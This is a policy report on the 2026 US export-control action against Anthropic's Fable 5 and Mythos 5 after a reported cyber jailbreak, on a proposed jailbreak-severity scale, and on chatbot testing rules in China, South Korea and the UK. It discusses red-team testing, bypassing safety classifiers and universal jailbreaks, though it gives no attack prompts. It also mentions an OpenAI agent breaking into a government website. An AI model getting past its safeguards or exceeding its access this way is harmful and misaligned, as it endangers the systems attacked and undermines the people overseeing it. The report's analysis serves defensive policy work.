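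After Amazon's findings reached the government, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It ordered the company not to give foreign nationals in any country access to either model without a licence. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

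The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those partners (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because Anthropic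 could control who used it.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What Anthropic changed

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's measurement, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. This figure covers only that technique, so it does not predict how well the model would resist a new one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the model can still find the flaws described in Amazon's report. The classifier works by recognising the request and sending it elsewhere.

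It sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and tells the user. But Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same flaws, so someone who repeated Amazon's experiment might get much the same help from it. That would be consistent with Anthropic's view that the help was never dangerous, but it makes the fix look more like a settlement with the government than a large gain in safety.

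The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often. Fable 5's filters were already strict. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) gives a first-hand account of the filters moving a conversation from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 during a search for recent research on jailbreaks.

### The legal power behind the letter

Export controls limit what American companies may send abroad, such as advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them, normally through published rules and lists. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Lawfare explains that these letters avoid the delay of public consultation on a new regulation.

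Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, neither of which sets a standard for a model's safeguards. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 concerns interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers items that could reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Commerce had never used these powers in this way. The regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter restricted foreign nationals of every country, including allies. According to Mayer Brown, this was also the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Earlier rules had dealt with model weights.

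The hardest legal question is whether using a model counts as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never receives the weights. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. The bill suggests that some lawmakers think BIS lacks this power.

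Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply based on distillation, in which a foreign company could ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Access might therefore eventually reveal the technology. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules don't treat ordinary software that way. Showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, which programmers write and read, can count as an export. Giving the same person the machine-readable version does not count as one, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

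The letter was not obviously unlawful, however, and Lawfare describes the legal framework as "at least a facially plausible" one. House members were more cautious. Their 18 June letter, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), described the action as a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the whole AI industry.

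Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide whether such an order is lawful.

### Was the response justified?

Officials blamed Anthropic's conduct as well as the jailbreak. A senior administration official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

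The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a second-hand account of press reports, gives more of the officials' version. The officials had asked the National Security Agency to look at Amazon's findings and believed they had "proof". They urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with them on the problem. Chief executive Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". The controls followed shortly afterwards. If this account is right, Anthropic might have avoided them by pausing the model for a few days.

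Anthropic thought there was too little evidence to justify a pause. It said the government had described the evidence only verbally when the letter arrived. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company had explained to officials that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that other models could achieve the same result (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Anthropic later published tests to support this. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit only one of the flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners could not deny Chinese intelligence this particular kind of help, because Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, can provide it too.

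Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Moussouris, an outside expert, reached a similar conclusion. She told Axios that the controls seemed "way out of line" with what Amazon had found, and she titled her own post "The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense". Other cybersecurity experts were urging Washington to lift the ban by 15 June, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

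The officials still had some reason to be cautious. Amazon's researchers tested the jailbreak on flaws that were already public or that they had planted. Such a test can show that a filter failed, but not whether the jailbreak would help someone use the model to find difficult, unknown flaws, which is the ability that makes the underlying model dangerous. Anthropic concluded that it would not, but officials who learned of the jailbreak within three days of launch could reasonably have wanted someone to check before millions more people used the model.

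This argument supports a brief pause better than it supports the letter Commerce sent. If officials wanted Anthropic to fix a particular weakness, they had good reason to tell the company what it was. The letter also covered Mythos 5, although the reported jailbreak bypassed Fable 5's filters and Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners. Commerce may have been more worried about the underlying model's abilities than about the jailbreak.

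S&P Global (2026) reported in July on a congressional hearing at which Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision. Kessler would not confirm or deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He acknowledged that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and said they did not need to.

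When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that CAISI was responsible for that work and already tested Anthropic's models under a standing agreement. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when Commerce restricted it, and it is hard to see what level of robustness would have satisfied the department.

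### Anthropic's severity scale

The dispute was largely about how serious one jailbreak was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version at the start of July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking.

The scale builds on the way Anthropic's filters sort requests. Anthropic divides them into four categories:

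- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware, which the filters should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do. The filters block this too.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. The filters block much of this as a safety margin.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging, which the filters should allow.

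Jailbreaks that reach only the safety margin do little harm, and Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in this group. Narrow jailbreaks that unlock one dangerous behaviour are more serious, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious.

To grade a jailbreak, an assessor scores it on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Widely available tools or models can do the same thing | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up an expert's work |
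| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation measure different kinds of skill. A jailbreak might give an expert hacker valuable help but work only for someone very good at manipulating language models. It would then score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

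The assessor adds up the four scores:

total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponisation + discoverability

The total corresponds to one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and grades the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

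Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two examples of how Anthropic rates jailbreaks. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many hacking tasks as CJS-4, and a harmless example of a database attack, of the kind found in common tutorials, as CJS-0.

Adding scores together can give very different jailbreaks the same grade. Suppose one jailbreak gives expert-level help with a single flaw but is hard to use and remains secret, so it scores 4 for capability gain and zero on everything else. Another scores 1 on every axis. Both total 4, so they start at the same level, although the first might be far more valuable to a skilled attacker.

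Partly for this reason, the total sets only a minimum level, which an assessor may raise but never lower. Reasons to raise it include a dangerous output (such as a new critical flaw in widely used software), a weakness that will take a long time to fix, or a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with another. The developer can dispute the score on an axis, but once the scores are settled, it cannot cite special circumstances to get a lower level.

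### The same output in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free component that many programs use to log their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers take control of a huge number of servers.

If someone had jailbroken a capable model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it, the jailbreak would have scored high for capability gain because no other tool could have found the flaw. If it worked only on Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, but an assessor could still have raised the jailbreak's level because the flaw was new, critical and in widely used software.

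If someone used the same jailbreak today and got the same output, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell. The assessor would stop there and grade the jailbreak CJS-0.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would probably get the same grade, because other models could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration, making its capability gain zero. The finding that led to a worldwide withdrawal would then be rated at the bottom of the scale, unless an assessor found a reason to raise it. That rating would not settle who was right in June, because Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and built its own main argument into the first axis.

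The moving baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, because a company with limited staff should not spend a week blocking help that anyone can get elsewhere. But it would work badly as a legal minimum. If another developer released a model that was as good at hacking as Fable 5 but had almost no safeguards, criminals would be better off, yet many jailbreaks of Fable 5 would drop to CJS-0. A rule based on capability gain would therefore become looser whenever a powerful, poorly defended model came out, whereas FAR.AI's proposed minimum becomes stricter as the best-defended companies improve.

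### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave software makers, security teams and regulators a common way to discuss how bad a flaw was. Many organisations then used it to decide which flaws to fix first, but it works much less well for that purpose.

A CVSS base score describes a flaw in isolation. A flaw on a bank's public website gets the same base score as the same flaw on a test computer with no internet connection, although the website is far more urgent. The base score also doesn't show whether criminals are using the flaw. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random.

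Security specialists have developed two main alternatives to CVSS. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can reduce risk as much as a CVSS-based approach with an eighth of the work. The other is SSVC, a decision method that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has adopted in place of CVSS for telling federal agencies what to repair.

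Anthropic's scale, CJS, is more useful than CVSS for deciding which jailbreaks to fix, because its scores change as attackers' other options change. Log4Shell still has the maximum CVSS base score of 10 five years after it became public, while a jailbreak that gets a model to find it is now CJS-0. CVSS describes the danger to a computer that still has the flaw, whereas CJS describes what an attacker gains from a jailbreak.

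The scale repeats another problem by ignoring where a model is used. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's live systems on its own. The same jailbreak could be a nuisance in the chatbot and a disaster in the agent, but it would have the same CJS level in both. The scale also has no equivalent of EPSS. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain a technique, not how likely anyone is to use it.

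### Who would do the grading?

The severity rating the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November closely resembles Anthropic's scale. The criteria Ferreira lists match all of Anthropic's axes except discoverability. The Forum's members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so both proposals come from largely the same companies.

The Frontier Model Forum had already noted in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) that every member's safety framework treated advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that setting and testing thresholds for them could be challenging. A severity rating addresses a smaller problem, because it applies to one jailbreak at a time and doesn't measure the total risk a model may pose.

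An industry body is somewhat better suited than a single developer to rate jailbreaks, but the companies would still be writing the scale for their own models' failures. A software maker scoring its own flaws has the same conflict of interest. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent group such as OWASP, whose scoring system for AI vulnerabilities has reached version 0.8 and covers poisoned training data and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, and so also has an interest in who writes the scale.

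Each developer currently decides for itself how serious a reported jailbreak is. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and co-authors, says that labs listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Anthropic added a way to report hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model came back online.

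A shared scale would make these arguments more precise, but it wouldn't end them. In the Amazon case, Commerce could have argued that the capability gain was above zero because nobody had tried the jailbreak on harder flaws. Anthropic could have replied that an assessor should score only what the jailbreak had been shown to do. Both readings are reasonable, so the scale would need a rule about how much testing an assessor must do before scoring the gain as zero.

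The scale also has no rule for what must happen at each grade. Anthropic promises to start work on a fix immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. It does not name a level at which it would withdraw a model, and no government has agreed not to intervene if a model's jailbreaks stay below a certain level.

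### A sanction without a published requirement

The June letter did surprisingly well on the four-part test. It imposed a legal duty on Anthropic, at least until a court ruled otherwise. Amazon provided an outside check, and the National Security Agency reportedly provided another. The sanction was severe, since Anthropic lost all use of its two newest products and faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed. By comparison, California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation of its frontier AI law.

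No published document specified how robust Fable 5 had to be, and the letter did not include conditions for lifting the controls. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the clearest public answer in a post quoted in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. He hoped that Anthropic "remediates the safety issue" so that Fable 5 could return. Anthropic had to negotiate its requirement after the government had taken the model offline, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can read the safety rules before it designs an airliner.

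Other developers cannot easily tell from this case how well a model must resist jailbreaks to avoid restrictions. In July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 and 448 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, yet there is no public sign that Commerce restricted Grok 4.5. The government may have had a good reason to treat them differently, since Fable 5 is built on a model with exceptional hacking ability and a failure of its safeguards could do more harm. But if the required level of resistance depends on a model's abilities, developers need to know how.

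The episode seems to have influenced developers anyway. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another company announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its next models to a small group of partners first. It called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

That process is voluntary under the June executive order, which lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. But Kessler warned at the hearing that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that don't take part. Lutnick also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Developers therefore have a strong reason to seek approval, even though no law requires it and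 nobody has published the criteria.

Unclear criteria also encourage developers to block too much. If a company doesn't know which jailbreak might get its model taken offline, its safest choice is a stricter filter. People who write and repair software then get more refusals, as happened with Anthropic's new classifier.

Some members of Congress objected to the method. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules for everyone. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

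Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear rules based on technical facts. When the controls ended, the company promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and help write a voluntary industry standard.

The Commerce Department could make its position clearer without a new statute. The law firm Mayer Brown suggests that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could publish a control in a temporary category of its export list, using technical measurements to identify the models that concern the government. Developers could then check before a launch whether they needed a licence. BIS would still have to add a test of the safeguards, because a control based on a model's abilities would not specify how hard the model must be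 to jailbreak.

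## Does any other country set a pass mark?

China requires companies to test chatbots against numerical limits before offering them to the Chinese public. For example, a chatbot may give no more than 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions. But the tests mostly check for content that China prohibits, and a service can pass without being tested against any jailbreaks. South Korea and the United Kingdom have no comparable figures.

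### How a chatbot gets registered in China

The legal duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies in July 2023. A provider must file its service with the authorities before launch if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot. If a provider breaks the rules, regulators can warn it, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

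The Interim Measures contain no pass marks. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that they govern services directly, while more technical documents supply the practical detail. The main one is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Under it, providers are to assess their services against a list of requirements and submit the report when they file. A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model must choose a model that is already on file.

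A national standard with nearly the same tests took effect on 1 November 2025. It is GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). An online catalogue of Chinese standards classes it as "recommended", so it isn't binding by itself. But its introduction states that it supports filing and registration, and regulators can use it to judge the services that companies must submit, which gives it legal weight.

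### The tests and their pass marks

Both documents describe three tests of a model's answers. The provider writes a bank of questions for each test and draws a random sample from it.

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Result that fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 101 unacceptable answers |
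| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused | 16 questions not refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused | 16 refusals |

The last column is calculated from the smallest samples. The first test requires 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 (90%), so a service fails with 101 unacceptable ones. The other two allow 15 mistakes out of 300 (5%), so a service fails with 16.

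The third test limits over-refusal, which FAR.AI's proposed minimum does not. The test's questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question.

The first test is also strict in that the national standard applies the 90% rate to what the model produces before any further processing. A filter that deletes bad answers afterwards can't improve the score, whereas a developer's outer filter can improve the score on Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark.

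With a sample of 1,000, luck has little effect on the result. A model that gave unacceptable answers 12% of the time would have at most about a 3% chance of passing. The provider chooses the questions, and that choice matters much more. Two competent assessors could count failures the same way and still reach opposite verdicts if one used an easy question bank and the other a hard one.

A provider may be able to train its model on the test questions. The national standard suggests collecting questions that draw risky answers from a model, using them to improve the model, and then testing it again, but it does not require the provider to keep those questions out of the final assessment. Both documents call for monthly updates to the test banks, which would help only if the new questions were different enough from the old ones.

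The pass marks are also less rigid than they look. Under TC260's rules, a service that misses some requirements gets the overall result "partially met". The provider must explain the failure and either describe its plan to fix it or show that another measure works equally well. The rules do not require the authorities to reject such a service. The national standard keeps the 90% figure among its main requirements but moves the two refusal rates to an appendix labelled "for reference".

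### What the tests measure

The first test covers 31 risks. Eight are violations of what the standard calls "socialist core values", including subversion of the state, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice.

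The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14:

17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130

The provider can distribute the remaining 870 questions as it likes.

None of the 31 risks is specifically about weapons or hacking. An assessor could count instructions for making a nerve agent as endangering someone's health, but a bank of 2,000 questions has to include only 20 on that risk. About ten of those would appear in a random sample of 1,000, and failing all ten would account for only a tenth of the failures a model is allowed.

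In 2024, TC260 asked providers to pay attention to the possibility that AI could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test to this request, and the national standard does not include the request.

The tests cover deliberate attacks even less. A model only has to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and a jailbreak usually disguises its purpose. A provider could choose to add jailbreaks to its question bank. But if 100 of the 1,000 sampled questions were jailbreaks and every one succeeded, the service would pass the first test as long as all its other answers were acceptable.

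A separate provision of GB/T 45654-2025 does require providers to monitor what users type for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. The assessor checks this by reading the provider's monitoring policy, attack detection plan and logs. The provision sets no required success rate and doesn't require the assessor to attempt any attacks, so it is a process standard much like ETSI's.

One of TC260's rules could slow down a persistent attacker. If a user enters illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day, the provider must take measures such as suspending service. If each attempt independently had a 1.4% chance of succeeding, five attempts would give an attacker about a 7% chance of at least one success, compared with 51% for fifty. But the provider has to recognise the attempts first, and a good jailbreak may look harmless. The national standard keeps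 suspension but lets each provider choose how many attempts trigger it.

### How do Chinese models cope with jailbreaks?

The clearest published comparison is CAISI's September 2025 test of models from DeepSeek, which helped draft the national standard. A year and a half after TC260 published its pass marks, DeepSeek's most secure model still complied with 94% of malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, far more than the American models did.

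This evidence covers one developer and comes from an agency of a rival government. DeepSeek's own chatbot may also have filters that the model alone lacks. Still, the gap is very large, and the Chinese tests give a developer little reason to close it. The tests apply to services offered to the public, so they do little about people who download a Chinese model's weights and run it themselves.

Grok 4.5, an American model, shows the same difference between plain questions and attacks. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of FAR.AI's undisguised requests, well within China's 10% limit, but it had far more universal jailbreaks than any of the other three models on the leaderboard.

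For prohibited content, China's system comes closer to passing the four-part test than the EU's robustness rules do. It has numerical requirements, a legal duty to file, a regulator that receives the results, and the power to keep a service off the market. Outside verification is the weakest part, because a provider may do its own assessment, which three responsible managers, including the company's legal representative, normally have to sign. In a note to its translation of the national standard, CSET also doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

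The same system sets no pass mark for resistance to jailbreaks. Its existing pass marks can keep a chatbot off the market for talking about separatism, but they don't limit how easily a determined user can get help with a weapon.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), or the AI Basic Act, is aimed more directly at frontier models. It took effect on 22 January 2026, and its main safety duties are in Article 32.

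According to ZDNet Korea, these duties apply only if a system's training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it uses the most advanced AI technology, and it could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. California's compute threshold is also 10²⁶. The EU presumes that its duties apply to a model above its threshold, but South Korea makes no such presumption, so a developer could still argue that its system fails one of the other conditions.

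A developer whose system qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results of all this to the Minister of Science and ICT. A draft notice that Baker Botts describes adds detail on each step and sets reporting deadlines.

These are also process requirements. A developer could list jailbreaks as a risk, test for them, add a filter and report that half the attacks still worked. The ministry might object, but Article 32 sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed.

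South Korea's penalties are small. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* reports that the authorities will first order companies to correct problems, then fine those that persistently fail to comply up to 30 million won. That is about $20,000, or roughly half a minute of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The EU could fine the same developer hundreds of millions of euros.

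The law firm Cooley (2026) lists refusing a government inspection and failing to appoint a Korean representative among the other breaches that can lead to a fine. Requiring a representative matters because most frontier developers are foreign, and it gives the ministry someone in South Korea to deal with. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a company with no Korean office may need a representative if it has total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in the country.

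For now, even the small fines are mostly on hold. Shortly before the law took effect, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry had rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. Instead, it announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally put off investigations and fines except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. A developer with weak safeguards is therefore unlikely to be investigated during this period unless serious harm has already occurred.

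IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the government designed the law to have no real consequences. It quotes official documents in which the ministry aims for an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". That seems a fair description of the first year, although the ministry could begin enforcing the law in 2027 without new legislation.

Some South Korean lawmakers want stronger rules. In August, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine bills to amend the Act, all proposed within about six weeks. The sponsors of one bill argued that the current law lacks separate safety management for high-risk models. Their bill would let the state designate and supervise models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety.

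Another bill would make companies define an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems. This would turn part of David C's advice on prompt injection into law. It could reduce the damage from an attack without setting a pass mark for the model, and an inspector could check compliance by looking at the agent's settings.

### The United Kingdom and the Manchester Compact

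The UK has no statute that requires frontier models to resist attack. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement on safeguards before it introduces dedicated AI legislation.

The planned agreement is the Manchester Compact, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November 2026. Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and hopes to agree the compact there. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

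1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Jailbreaks fit best under the fourth, which is the vaguest. The third could provide outside verification, but the experts would need to know what level of resistance to check for.

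The AI Security Institute, which is already working on voluntary best practice for developers, will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. These could include a method for testing safeguards. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could reach the developers of nearly all frontier models. But G20 agreements are political commitments, so each member would have to write any agreement into its own law before it could penalise a developer.

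The British government plans one binding measure on security, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would increase fines for poor security. The Prime Minister's Office says the bill would also cover data centres and managed IT providers. It could therefore affect a hospital hit by an AI-assisted attack, or the data centre that a model runs on, but the government has announced no requirement in the bill for how well the model itself resists jailbreaks.

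Australia has gone further by announcing plans for a frontier AI law. According to ZDNet Korea, the law would require independent evaluation and incident reporting, and the government would create a dedicated regulator. The plans were announced after one of OpenAI's agents broke into a government website and the government judged that it had received too little information. The government has not yet decided exactly which developers the law will cover or when their duties will begin.

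## What would it take to enforce a robustness requirement?

A law could meet the four-part test if it specified how to test safeguards, put an agency in charge of the pass mark, had outsiders run the tests, and banned failing models from the market. Regulators already do each of these things in other industries. Some of the arguments that a binding rule would not work for AI are much stronger than others.

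### Zero jailbreaks is the wrong target

No known safeguard stops every attack. FAR.AI's July test found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper wrote in August that someone had used one to get the model's help with cyberattacks. A rule that allowed no jailbreaks would either ban every frontier model or go unenforced.

A rule could instead set a threshold, and there are at least three ways to express one. A threshold in dollars, based on something like FAR.AI's estimate of what it costs to break a model, would depend partly on the developer's prices, so halving them would make the model cheaper to break even if its safeguards hadn't changed. A threshold based on severity becomes looser when a badly defended rival model starts giving everyone the same help. A threshold in expert hours avoids both problems, but the hours needed depend on the experts, so the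 rule would have to specify their skills and tools.

Luck also affects the result. Suppose that a red team needs an average of *T* hours to find a universal jailbreak, and that its chance of success is the same in every hour. The chance that it finds nothing in *t* hours is:

e^(−t/T)

The table applies this to two imaginary models.

| | Weaker model (*T* = 400 hours) | Stronger model (*T* = 2,000 hours) |
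| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of passing a 200-hour test | 61% | 90% |
| Chance of passing a 1,000-hour test | 8% | 61% |

The short test passes most weak models and the long one fails many strong ones, so a regulator would have to decide which error is worse. It would also have to count every test, because if the weaker model's developer could hire a new team after each failure, the developer would have a 94% chance of passing the 200-hour test within three tries.

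A regulator might be able to address prompt injection by restricting what agents can access and do, instead of measuring how often attacks succeed. Meserole (2026) told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony as head of the Frontier Model Forum, that agents are most exposed when they combine access to private data, contact with untrusted material and a way to send information out. He suggests that no single agent should have all three in higher-risk uses. As with the South Korean bill on agents' permissions, an inspector could check compliance without attacking the model, but the rule would make some agents less useful.

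### Keeping the test up to date

Attackers change their methods faster than legislatures change laws, and agencies can be slow too. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and Mitch and colleagues report that some plants no longer found the standards relevant.

The usual solution is to put the duty in a statute and leave the technical details to a body that can revise them. In the American electricity industry, a body called NERC drafts security standards, and a federal regulator approves and enforces them. Under a similar AI law, developers and outside testers could propose new attacks every few months, and CAISI could decide which ones to add to the standard.

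If an unchanged model failed the updated test, the model would need fixing, but it would be unfair to fine its developer straight away. Several of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues propose start with a corrective action plan, under which the company must fix the problem or face a heavier penalty. For example, the developer might get 30 days to block the new attacks, and lose the right to sell the model only if it missed that deadline.

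### Secret tests and fair hearings

Developers can train against published attacks but can't easily contest secret ones. A regulator could partly solve this by running the test like a driving test, where learners know which manoeuvres the examiner might ask for and what counts as a fail, but not the route. It could publish the types of attack, the scoring rules and the pass mark, and keep the exact prompts secret. After the test, it could show the developer which attacks worked and allow challenges to individual results, such as an answer that the judge wrongly called dangerous. The next test would use new prompts, so the developer would gain little by blocking only the old ones.

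*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar balance for audits of AI companies. Auditors would protect their criteria against gaming and give companies a formal chance to correct factual errors, but not to influence the conclusions. A regulator could also publish its prompts once attackers had moved on to other methods, so that other researchers could check whether past tests had been fair.

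### Models that anyone can download

A robustness requirement is harder to enforce for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. A test of the developer's own chatbot therefore shows little about what an attacker can do with the weights.

A regulator could test the model without its safeguards before the developer publishes it. That would turn the robustness requirement into a limit on capability, because a model that gave expert help with weapons would fail however well its refusals worked.

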